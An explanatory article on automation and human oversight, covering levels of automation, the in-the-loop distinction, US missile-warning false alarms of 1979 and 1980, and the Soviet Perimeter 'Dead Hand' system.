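# How much computers already decide about nuclear weapons, markets and infrastructure

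## What it means for a computer to decide

People often say that computers already control nuclear weapons, stock markets and power grids. Computers do a great deal of the work in all three. Whether they control them depends on what "control" covers, and the word covers at least six steps:

1. Sensing: collecting measurements of what is going on.
2. Assessing: working out what the measurements mean.
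3. Choosing an option: picking one response from those available.
4. Authorising: giving the permission without which nothing happens.
5. Carrying out: putting the chosen response into effect.
6. Stopping: halting the action, or undoing it, once it has begun.

A bank's defence against stolen cards shows how these differ. Software records each payment (sensing) and estimates the chance that a thief is making it (assessing). At one bank, the software then proposes blocking the card, and a clerk has to agree. At another, the software blocks the card by itself, and the customer has to ring up and get someone to unblock it. A person authorises every block at the first bank but can only undo blocks at the second, even though a computer could be said to control the cards at both.

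Both banks use automation, which means a machine doing a task that a person would otherwise do. The machine may do only part of the task. *Automation*, a chapter of a textbook on human-computer interaction by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), quotes a definition from earlier research that covers functions a device performs "partially or fully". Only the second bank's software has decision authority, the power to choose an action and put it into effect without anyone's approval. A device decides in this sense if its output determines which action follows, whether or not it thinks or understands.

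### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on undersea robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles, particularly the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. An operator on the surface sees poorly through murky water and sends commands over an imperfect connection, so it helps to leave some of the movements to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated in 2000. The table paraphrases the version that Hornbæk and colleagues print and adds a column for what the person still does.

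| Level | What the computer does | What remains to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking the suggestion or ignoring it |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Carries it out after a set time | Vetoing before the time runs out |
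| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | Possibly nothing |
| 10 | Chooses and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that there is a sudden break between levels 5 and 6, although the person's authority seems to decline gradually down the table. At level 5, the machine cannot act until the person approves. At level 6, it acts when a countdown ends unless the person vetoes the action. An operator who steps away without responding therefore blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

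A single number is also too crude to describe how automated a system is, because most systems automate some parts of a task much more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out) and rate the automation of each stage separately. For example, a spell checker that underlines mistakes is highly automated at the analysis stage, since it examines every word without being asked. The decision stage is manual, because the writer decides whether the word is wrong and what to put instead. Phone software that corrects the word unasked automates that stage too.

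The four stages correspond to sensing, assessing, choosing and carrying out. Authorising and stopping have no stage of their own, although levels 5 and 6 include them. Both are worth treating separately because people expect a human to be involved at these points when the system is dangerous.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The loop in these phrases comes from control engineering. A sensor sends readings to a controller, the controller drives a motor or a valve, and the sensor measures the result. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe a diagram by Sheridan and co-workers as perhaps one of the earliest to add a human supervisor to that loop.

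A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if the system acts and no person can intervene in time, or at all. The difference between being in the loop and on it is what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux draw the distinction in roughly this way. This test works better than asking how closely the person is involved, because someone may watch a screen closely all day and still have no part in what the machine does unless she intervenes.

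Decision support is software that gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the choice to a person. It covers levels 2 to 4. MITRE's *Lessons lost automation in aviation definition of automation* describes a 1995 scale by Endsley and Kiris that puts decision support just above no automation, because the system makes suggestions but the human still decides and acts. In the next mode up, the system decides and the human only concurs. The two modes can look almost identical on a screen, since both can appear as a recommendation with a button under it.

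One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks the driver for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, but if she can adjust its sensitivity beforehand, she still has some influence over it. Baum and Laux count this as an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop. A plainer name is delegation in advance, since people set the conditions and the system acts when they are met. It should be kept separate from being on the loop, because setting the sensitivity beforehand does not let the driver call off a particular braking. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore has to be answered for each kind of action rather than for the car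 as a whole.

Official usage is inconsistent, especially about weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, attributes its definition of "in the loop" to the US Department of Defense in 2012: weapons that "require human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the department revised its autonomous weapons policy in January 2023, points out that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". Both are probably right, and others probably attached the label to a category that the department had described in different words.

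"Autonomous" is more ambiguous. The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* equates lethal weapons of this kind with "human out of the loop" and contrasts them with weapons that have a human on the loop. But the 2023 directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone can stop the weapon. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, so the official wording may well keep changing.

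Wilson and colleagues argue, more harshly, that "human in the loop" has become a reassurance people offer without saying what the human does. They cite a review by Vaccaro and co-workers of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. This is good evidence against the assumption that adding a person always helps. It is weaker evidence against keeping a person as a check on a rare catastrophe, because someone who slightly lowers average performance could still be worth having if they catch the error that would cause it.

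### A fixed rule is an earlier decision

A simple device such as a thermostat follows a rule that a person chose in advance. Somebody decides in October that the boiler should light whenever the temperature falls below 18 degrees, and the thermostat applies that decision every night until spring. When the boiler lights at three in the morning, it does so because of a choice made months before by a person who didn't know what that particular night would be like.

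The rule also contains a judgement about what matters. Hornbæk and colleagues separate analysis from decision on this ground: automating a decision requires assumptions, open or hidden, about costs and values. Imagine sprinklers that open when their sensors put the probability of fire above some threshold. Let $p$ be that probability, $L$ the loss if a fire burns on, and $C$ the cost of soaking the room for nothing. If the water reliably puts the fire out, opening the valves is worthwhile when

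$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

A designer who sets the threshold at 1 percent has in effect judged a missed fire to be 99 times as bad as a needless soaking. At 50 percent, the two would count as equally bad. Many designers never write this comparison down, but the threshold they choose implies one. It also determines how often the building will have a false alarm, a warning of an event that is not happening.

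The designer cannot examine each case as it arises. If nobody planned for steam from a kettle, it may trigger the sensors as smoke does and open the valves. A person who had to approve each release of water could check the kitchen first.

Fixed rules like these are the oldest kind of automation. Someone writes the rules, and others can read them to work out what the device will do in a given situation, though many interacting rules can still produce surprises.

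In machine learning, engineers instead fit the software's behaviour to data, for instance by adjusting a program until it separates past fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. People still choose the examples, the goal and the threshold for blocking a card, but nobody wrote the rule that connects a payment to its score, and often nobody can state it. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents AI as a further form of automation, citing Sheridan's account of a system that senses, decides and acts by "rules (or learned policies)". On that view, the six steps apply unchanged to learned systems, but it is harder to foresee what those systems will do.

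An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, accounts and networks. Asked to arrange a trip, it might search for flights, compare them, fill in the forms and pay. Unless its designers build in points where it must wait for approval, the person authorises the task and the access, and the agent selects the individual actions. This too is delegation in advance, under much looser conditions than a thermostat's. (Whether it makes AI a new problem or an old one on a larger scale depends on the permissions that organisations actually give to agents.)

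A system's authority does not depend on how sophisticated it is. A thermostat has complete authority over the boiler, while a fraud detector built on the latest machine learning may have none if a clerk must approve every block. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that American policy classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less by how advanced the technology is.

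### The time test

A veto is real only if there is time to use it. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, all before the harm occurs:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The first term starts when the system begins to go wrong, so it includes any delay before an alarm sounds. The last term on the left includes the time the machine takes to respond to the stop command.

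Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to notice a warning light, 60 to understand it, 30 to decide what to do and 10 to stop the machine, for a total of 110 seconds. (These figures are invented, and real ones differ enormously from job to job.) If the harm comes after 30 seconds, she is still working out what the light means when it happens. For this fault she is out of the loop, even if her stop button works perfectly and the manual says she is in the loop. If the harm comes after 20 minutes, she has about 18 minutes to spare and could check a second instrument or call a colleague.

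But twenty minutes is not always enough. If understanding the fault takes a 10-minute call to another control room, and finding and briefing the superior who must decide takes another 12 minutes, then with the same 10 seconds at each end the total is 22 minutes and 20 seconds. The veto comes more than two minutes too late. Conversely, a person who has drilled one response to one alarm might respond in under 30 seconds. She is faster because she doesn't think the matter through afresh, so whoever wrote the drill did much of the deciding.

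When harm builds up gradually, whether an operator's veto is timely depends on how much harm occurs before it takes effect. If a faulty program loses $1,000 a second and the operator needs 110 seconds to stop it, the firm loses $110,000. Her veto counts as timely if the firm can bear that loss.

Unfortunately, automation tends to lengthen the time people need to respond. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs whose holders have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". As Hornbæk and colleagues summarise it, Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", published the same year, argues that people who only supervise a machine lose practice and find it hard to stay attentive, so they are least ready when the machine fails and they have to take over. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*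 (2014) tested participants on simulated piloting tasks. They responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but they kept control of weapon release than when the computer did everything. This one experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real control room, but it suggests that leaving people part of the job helps to keep them alert.

Having enough time does not guarantee a good decision either. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. An operator who has 20 minutes to decide may take two seconds to press "approve". Baum and Laux point out that she is still in the loop, since nothing happens without her click, but provides no meaningful oversight. Experiments, such as those on software that recommends targets, can measure how often people approve this quickly.

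For any system that computers supposedly control, four questions establish how much the computer decides:

1. What does the computer assess? It may only report measurements, or it may declare that an attack, a fraud or a fault is under way.
2. Who authorises the action? The answer may be a named person each time, or nobody once the system is switched on.
3. Can anyone stop it in time? This requires a stop that works, a person with the power to use it, and enough time before the harm.
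4. Who set the rules beforehand? Someone chose the thresholds, the training data or the permissions, and that choice governs every case in which no one intervenes.

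## United States: from missile warning to launch order

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system that would warn the president of an attack and carry an order to the forces. It consists of satellites, radars, computers, command posts, aircraft, radio links and the people who operate them. Some estimates put it at about 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service.

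NC3 has to meet two conflicting demands, which *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls positive and negative control. Positive control means the forces can always use the weapons exactly as the president orders. Negative control means nobody can ever use them without the president's explicit authorisation. Extra locks and checks improve negative control, but each one could also delay or block a genuine order. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the pair as an "always/never" requirement and adds that an accident must never set off a weapon.

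### Detecting a launch

Infrared satellites would probably give the first sign of an attack, because a missile's burning motor is hot enough to see from space. In 1980 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two senators to investigate a run of false alarms, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how detection worked at the time. The system compared each flare with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere give off similar heat, so the designers had to choose how sensitive to make the system. Their priority was not to miss a launch, and as a result the system produced a steady stream of detections that turned out to be harmless.

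Ground radars then look for the missile itself. They detect it later than the satellites do, because it must first climb above the horizon, but they are a useful check because they work on a different principle. Military planners call this dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service describes as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". A large fire might look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Radars can also give false alarms when an infrared satellite would detect no launch. In 1960 one in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

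Computers combine the data from all these sensors and send the result to the command posts. Up to this point everything can happen without anyone's approval: the detection, the tracking, the count of missiles and the transmission of the warning. (Whether machine learning should do more of this work is a separate dispute, and the subject of several official pledges.)

### Deciding whether the warning is real

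Human officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, then judge whether the data indicate an attack. In 1980 three other command posts also monitored the warning data: that of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a backup centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which passed its analysis to the other three. Hart and Goldwater favoured keeping the command that judges an attack separate from the one that would respond to it, though they admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question.

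If the data looked threatening or unclear, the posts held one of three grades of conference call. A missile display conference brought together the duty officers. In 1979 and the first half of 1980 there were 3,703 routine ones, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. A threat assessment conference added senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference would have added the president. Nobody had ever called one when Hart and Goldwater wrote. President Carter did practise with a mock attack in October 1977, and came away thinking that too many people were on the line, according to the National Security Archive.

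Four alarms reached the middle grade in those eighteen months, each with a different cause. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon connected Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, to a call about an apparent submarine-launched missile. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told his superior, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had in fact detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The March 1980 alarm came from real missiles that the Soviet Union had fired for training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the projected track of one crossed Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, began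 inside NORAD's own computers.

How much time the officers have depends on where the missile is launched. A land-based intercontinental missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to arrive. The satellites of the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning, compared with about 15 from the older radars. A submarine can fire from much closer, and an early radar network for detecting submarine launches gave only three to seven minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom, who found his October call "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

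### The president and the crews

If the warning held up, officers would brief the president on the attack and on responses that planners had already prepared. The president could pick one, ask for something else, wait, or do nothing. Advisers may argue, but neither they nor Congress can veto the president's decision, an arrangement known as sole authority. Under the same authority, the president could order a first strike without any warning from the sensors.

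To give the order, the president reads a code from a card. The code confirms to officers at the Pentagon that the speaker is the president, but not that the attack is real or the order is wise.

The order then goes out as an Emergency Action Message, a short coded instruction to the missile silos, bombers and submarines. Machines can transmit it within moments, but people have to act on it. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with the means to launch. In an underground launch centre, two officers compare the message with codes locked in a safe and must turn their switches together. A second pair in another launch centre normally has to do the same. The missile's own computers then control ignition, guidance and the release of the warheads.

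Nobody can recall an ICBM after launch, and the crew cannot destroy it in flight. Bombers can turn back if the order reaches them in time.

The number of people in this chain overstates how many would judge the decision. Only the president decides whether to fire. NORAD's officers judge whether the attack is real. The crews check that the order is genuine, but they don't have the sensor data, and questioning the order isn't their job.

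The hardest case is launch under attack, which means firing the land-based missiles after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Supporters argue that the silos are in known places, so missiles left in them may not survive. According to opponents, the president can wait for proof because submarines at sea are very hard to find and could retaliate hours or days later.

The option to launch under attack is publicly known. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, traced its place in war planning to the late 1970s. In 2013 the Obama administration said it wanted to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it. The government does not publish the detailed plans, what evidence would lead commanders to recommend the option, or how strongly they would press it. Officially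 the president makes the choice, and nothing public suggests that a computer could make it.

The option is demanding because it leaves the president so little time to decide. Suppose the satellites need 1 minute to report, the officers 6 to assess the report and the staff 5 to reach and brief the president, and that sending the order, carrying it out and getting the missiles clear take 8 more. These figures are illustrative, although the 6 minutes resembles a real case from 1979. The president would have 10 minutes to decide if the incoming missile's flight took 30 minutes, but none if a submarine-launched missile arrived in 15, because the other steps take 20.

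### 9 November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles approaching North America. The missiles were part of a simulated attack for testing NORAD's computers, and the test data had somehow reached the live display. As designed, the system then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

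Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for Carter. The operations staff could not tell at first that the attack was fake and began the procedures for a mass raid. But SAC and the Pentagon had direct lines from the sensors, and officers there noticed discrepancies within a minute. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars that should have been tracking them detected nothing. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident of this, perhaps because it counts from a different moment.

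By then ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, the latter without the president. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's account is probably more accurate because, although he had an interest in sounding reassuring, he was writing in secret to a president who could check.

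The false warning came from test software, and the National Security Archive describes as a distortion the many retellings that blame a technician for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but was refused the money. Afterwards Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance notice, and told Carter that this had made a repeat impossible. Carter wrote on the memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*.

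### 3 and 6 June 1980: a faulty chip

Seven months later a different part, a 46-cent chip, failed. NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by sending them constant test messages, which had the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May, SAC and the backup centre briefly received false reports of missiles, and NORAD began to investigate.

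At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC's staff called NORAD, where officers had no sign of any launch. Two minutes after the first display, the alarm sounded at the bomber bases, according to the timeline in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*. Crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The president's command aircraft taxied into position for take-off, according to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

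Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts had different numbers on their screens. Even so, the alarm lasted 32 minutes. Twenty-four minutes in, the duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference of that grade also triggers precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

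NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although the same kind of display had been wrong three days earlier. This time the officers resolved the warning without convening a threat assessment conference, and the president's aircraft did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

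Before June, NORAD's staff could not see what their system was sending to the other command posts, so when SAC called to ask about the missiles, NORAD was looking at different information from SAC. To fix the system, NORAD added a display of outgoing messages, an alarm for any message that reported an attack, and software to check that the system had not altered a message before sending it. It also removed the missile counts from the test messages. While officials reviewed the whole system, the command posts kept a secure telephone line open so that people could overrule a false display by voice.

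SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Under the new instructions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the sensor data in most conditions. Before the change, a human was between the display and the bombers, but he was only carrying out a fixed rule.

These documents also cast doubt on a famous story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski, who thought the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019)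 dates it to 3 June 1980.

June fits better, because that alarm came in the middle of the night and a chip that turns zeros into 2s could easily produce 2,200, but it could not produce 250. By the time of the June conference call, which Odom monitored, the command posts had already concluded that the data were wrong. Odom's real night-time scare had come the previous October, over a single missile. Brzezinski may well have received such a call on one of these nights, but the dates and numbers in the story cannot all be right, and it may combine several incidents.

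### How much one alarm is worth

A simple calculation shows why the officers' habit of checking one source against another makes sense. The numbers are invented, since the real ones are secret or unknown. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in 10 million. Each of two sensor systems detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 hour out of 10,000, or about once every 14 months.

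If one system raises an alarm, and nothing is known yet about the other, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the attack is real:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{10^{-7} \times 0.99}{10^{-7} \times 0.99 + (1-10^{-7}) \times 10^{-4}} \approx 0.001$$

The chance that an alarm signals a real attack is about 0.1 percent, even though the sensor seems very reliable, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

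Now suppose both systems raise an alarm in the same hour. If their errors are independent, the chance of two false alarms together is $10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$, and so

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{two alarms}) \approx \frac{10^{-7} \times 0.99^2}{10^{-7} \times 0.99^2 + 10^{-8}} \approx 0.91$$

This is the case for dual phenomenology, and it depends heavily on the two systems' false alarms being independent. If 1 percent of each system's false alarms come from a cause that also triggers the other system, such as a fault in a computer that handles data from both, the chance of a double false alarm rises a hundredfold, to about $10^{-6}$. Only about 9 percent of double alarms would then come from an actual attack.

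| What the officers see | Chance that an attack is under way |
| --- | --- |
| One alarm, other system not yet checked | About 0.1% |
| One alarm, other system working and silent | About 0.001% |
| Two alarms, errors fully independent | About 91% |
| Two alarms, 1% of false alarms with a shared cause | About 9% |

The second row is closest to what happened in 1979 and 1980, although those errors arose in the computers that combined and passed on the sensor data, rather than in the sensors. Using two kinds of sensor does not protect against such a fault, because the data from both pass through the same computers. Officers did not have to trust NORAD's computers because they had direct lines that bypassed them.

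The result also depends on the starting figure. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack in a given hour might be 1 in 10,000, and a single alarm from the same sensor would then raise it to about 50 percent. This supports an objection by Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents. As the National Security Archive summarises it, officials might have been jumpier and launched the bombers or done something worse if there had been serious tension between Washington and Moscow, or a Soviet missile test at the same moment. They would have had some reason to be jumpier, even though the machine was no more accurate.

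### How much the computers decide

Hart and Goldwater wrote that "even though we are dependent on computers", "we are not controlled by them". They were right about launching weapons. A computer at NORAD could show 1,400 missiles on a screen, but it could not authorise a response. If the president does nothing, no missile leaves its silo, so the president is in the loop by the test of what happens when the person does not act.

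They were less accurate about the steps before that. Computers determined when the alarm began and what the officers saw first, and a standing instruction determined most of what happened next. The bomber crews started their engines twice in four days because of a faulty chip. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and starting an engine commits nobody to an attack. That is fair, but Soviet officers might have seen the bombers getting ready without knowing why. When journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one and start a chain of alerts, a defense official could only hope that the other side had equally good safeguards.

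The people who caught these errors also had some luck, because the 2s appeared at random and the screens at different posts disagreed. A fault that produced a plausible attack, identical on every screen, would have taken longer to recognise. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge a warning that came from the satellites themselves. Hart and Goldwater also worried that officers might not recognise a real attack after a burst of stray data.

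Critics of launch under attack think the deadline is the main danger. A president with only a few minutes to decide cannot examine raw sensor data or learn how the radars work. The president would hear how confident the officers were, see a short list of prepared options and know that the silos might soon be destroyed. Approval could then become almost automatic, even though a human would still give it each time. Blair argued that launch under attack had weakened an older safeguard, waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

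This is a prediction about a situation that has never arisen, and a president might well refuse. But it is why some of these critics want to take the ICBMs off high alert, so that nobody could fire them within minutes of a warning. Supporters of the current posture reply that missiles off alert would be easier to destroy, and that putting them back on alert in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

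## The Soviet and Russian Perimeter system

Soviet leaders had as little time to respond to a missile attack as American presidents, and they feared that they would be its first target. According to the journalist David Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, this fear of "decapitation" went back to Leonid Brezhnev's rule (1964–1982). If an attack killed everyone who could order retaliation, the crews of the surviving missiles would never receive an order to launch. An enemy who expected this might be more willing to strike first.

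The Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, comes closer than any other known system to being a computer that launches nuclear weapons. How close it comes depends on a single step, and the people who should know disagree about that step.

The best-documented part of Perimeter is a set of rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. If an attack destroyed the ordinary communication lines, these command rockets would take off from hardened silos and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles while flying over them. Such rockets can work without a computer deciding anything, so their existence doesn't show whether a person or a computer would launch them. The United States had similar rockets during the Cold War, and people had to order their launch. Perimeter also belonged to a larger backup network that included command aircraft for the Soviet leaders, each trailing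 an antenna 8 kilometres long, according to a Russian news report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. The General Staff, the top military command, sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the missiles' unlock codes and enabled the station to act on its own. The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at a test site in southern Russia. The rocket took off and relayed the order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence saw two launches 40 minutes apart and at first thought them unremarkable.

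### The conditions for launch

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped to develop Perimeter, described its logic to the magazine *Wired* in 2009. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* summarises the same sequence:

1. Is the system switched on? A senior official would do this only in a crisis. Otherwise nothing further happens.
2. Has a nuclear weapon exploded on Soviet soil? The system checks seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors.
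3. Are the links to the General Staff still working? If they are, and some time passes without more signs of attack (probably between 15 minutes and an hour), the system shuts down, because living commanders can give the order themselves.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, who may launch the command rockets.

On this account, the computer does the sensing and assessing and determines who may authorise a launch, but it does not authorise the launch itself. The leader who switches the system on delegates that decision in advance to officers in a bunker, under conditions that a machine checks. The officers are in the loop, because no rocket launches unless they act.

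Their position would still be very different from a president's. They would know that the sensors had detected explosions and that nobody at headquarters was answering, and they would have no superior left to ask. Hoffman describes three duty officers in a bunker shaped like a globe, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), which draws on the *Wired* article, refers to a single man with a launch button.

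After the rockets took off, even fewer people would be involved. In Blair's account, the order they broadcast fires the missiles directly, including those on trucks. The local crews take no part, whereas American missiles need their launch crews.

### Conflicting testimony

Much of the first-hand evidence comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons designers around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* and noted that the witnesses contradicted one another about Dead Hand. The table adds the later accounts.

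| Source | Connection with the system | What would launch the command rockets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | Sensors, once someone had switched the system on in a crisis |
| Vitaly Katayev, 1993 | Former Communist Party official for defence policy | Sensors, once someone had activated the system by hand |
| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | Former General Staff adviser on strategy | Not sensors: the Soviets explored an automatic trigger and halted the work |
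| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Former deputy director of a missile research institute | Not sensors: he designed an automatic trigger, but the military rejected it |
| Blair, 1993 | American researcher who interviewed designers and operators | An automatic apparatus, with a small team for "certain mechanical procedures" |
| Blair, 2007 | The same | A "semi-automatic" system |
| Yarynich, 2009 | Developer | Duty officers |
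| Hoffman, 2009 | Journalist and historian of the arms race | Duty officers |
| Pavel Podvig | Researcher on Russian nuclear forces | A system that needs further human action before launch |

Korobushin and Katayev disagree less than they seem to. Korobushin told Hines that there was "no need for anyone to push a button", but also that the system was off and that people would activate it only in a crisis. Katayev stressed that people had to activate it by hand and said that sensors would do the rest. The two are not fully independent witnesses, since Hines and colleagues record that Korobushin gave his interview in Katayev's office and that Katayev joined in.

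General Korobushin told an American that the automatic trigger existed, but Danilevich and Surikov contradicted him. Danilevich said that the Soviets considered automatic systems "too dangerous and unreliable". Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the sensors that would launch the rockets, and that his institute's director and a senior party official had approved the design. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

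Surikov is a strong witness because he was describing the failure of his own project, which people rarely invent. But his knowledge was of his own design, and the military could have adopted someone else's. Korobushin was responsible for the control systems of the rocket forces, so he should have known what was in service. He also had a reason to exaggerate, since an American who believed in an automatic Dead Hand would be less likely to think a first strike could succeed. The record of his interview is a summary from notes, not a transcript, so it could have left out a qualification he made.

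Blair's accounts are easier to reconcile. His 1993 article already had a small team in the radio station. The machine in effect made the decision if the team only carried out a fixed procedure, but not if its members could refuse, in which case the decision was theirs. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. By 2007 he was calling the system semi-automatic, which is closer to Yarynich's version.

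Most of the evidence fits an account in which the Soviets built the command rockets and the sensors, considered letting the sensors launch the rockets, but kept people at the last step. Yarynich, Hoffman and Podvig all support this account, and it would explain why some officials remembered an automatic system and others remembered rejecting one. But it is a judgement about testimony. No public document shows how the trigger works or whether officers in the bunker would have felt free to refuse.

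### Whether Perimeter still works

Most accounts say Perimeter entered service in January 1985, although Katayev said it was working by the early 1980s. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Russia took it off duty in June 1995 as part of an arms control treaty. Russian Defense Policy repeats this claim with a question mark, and better-placed officers have since contradicted it.

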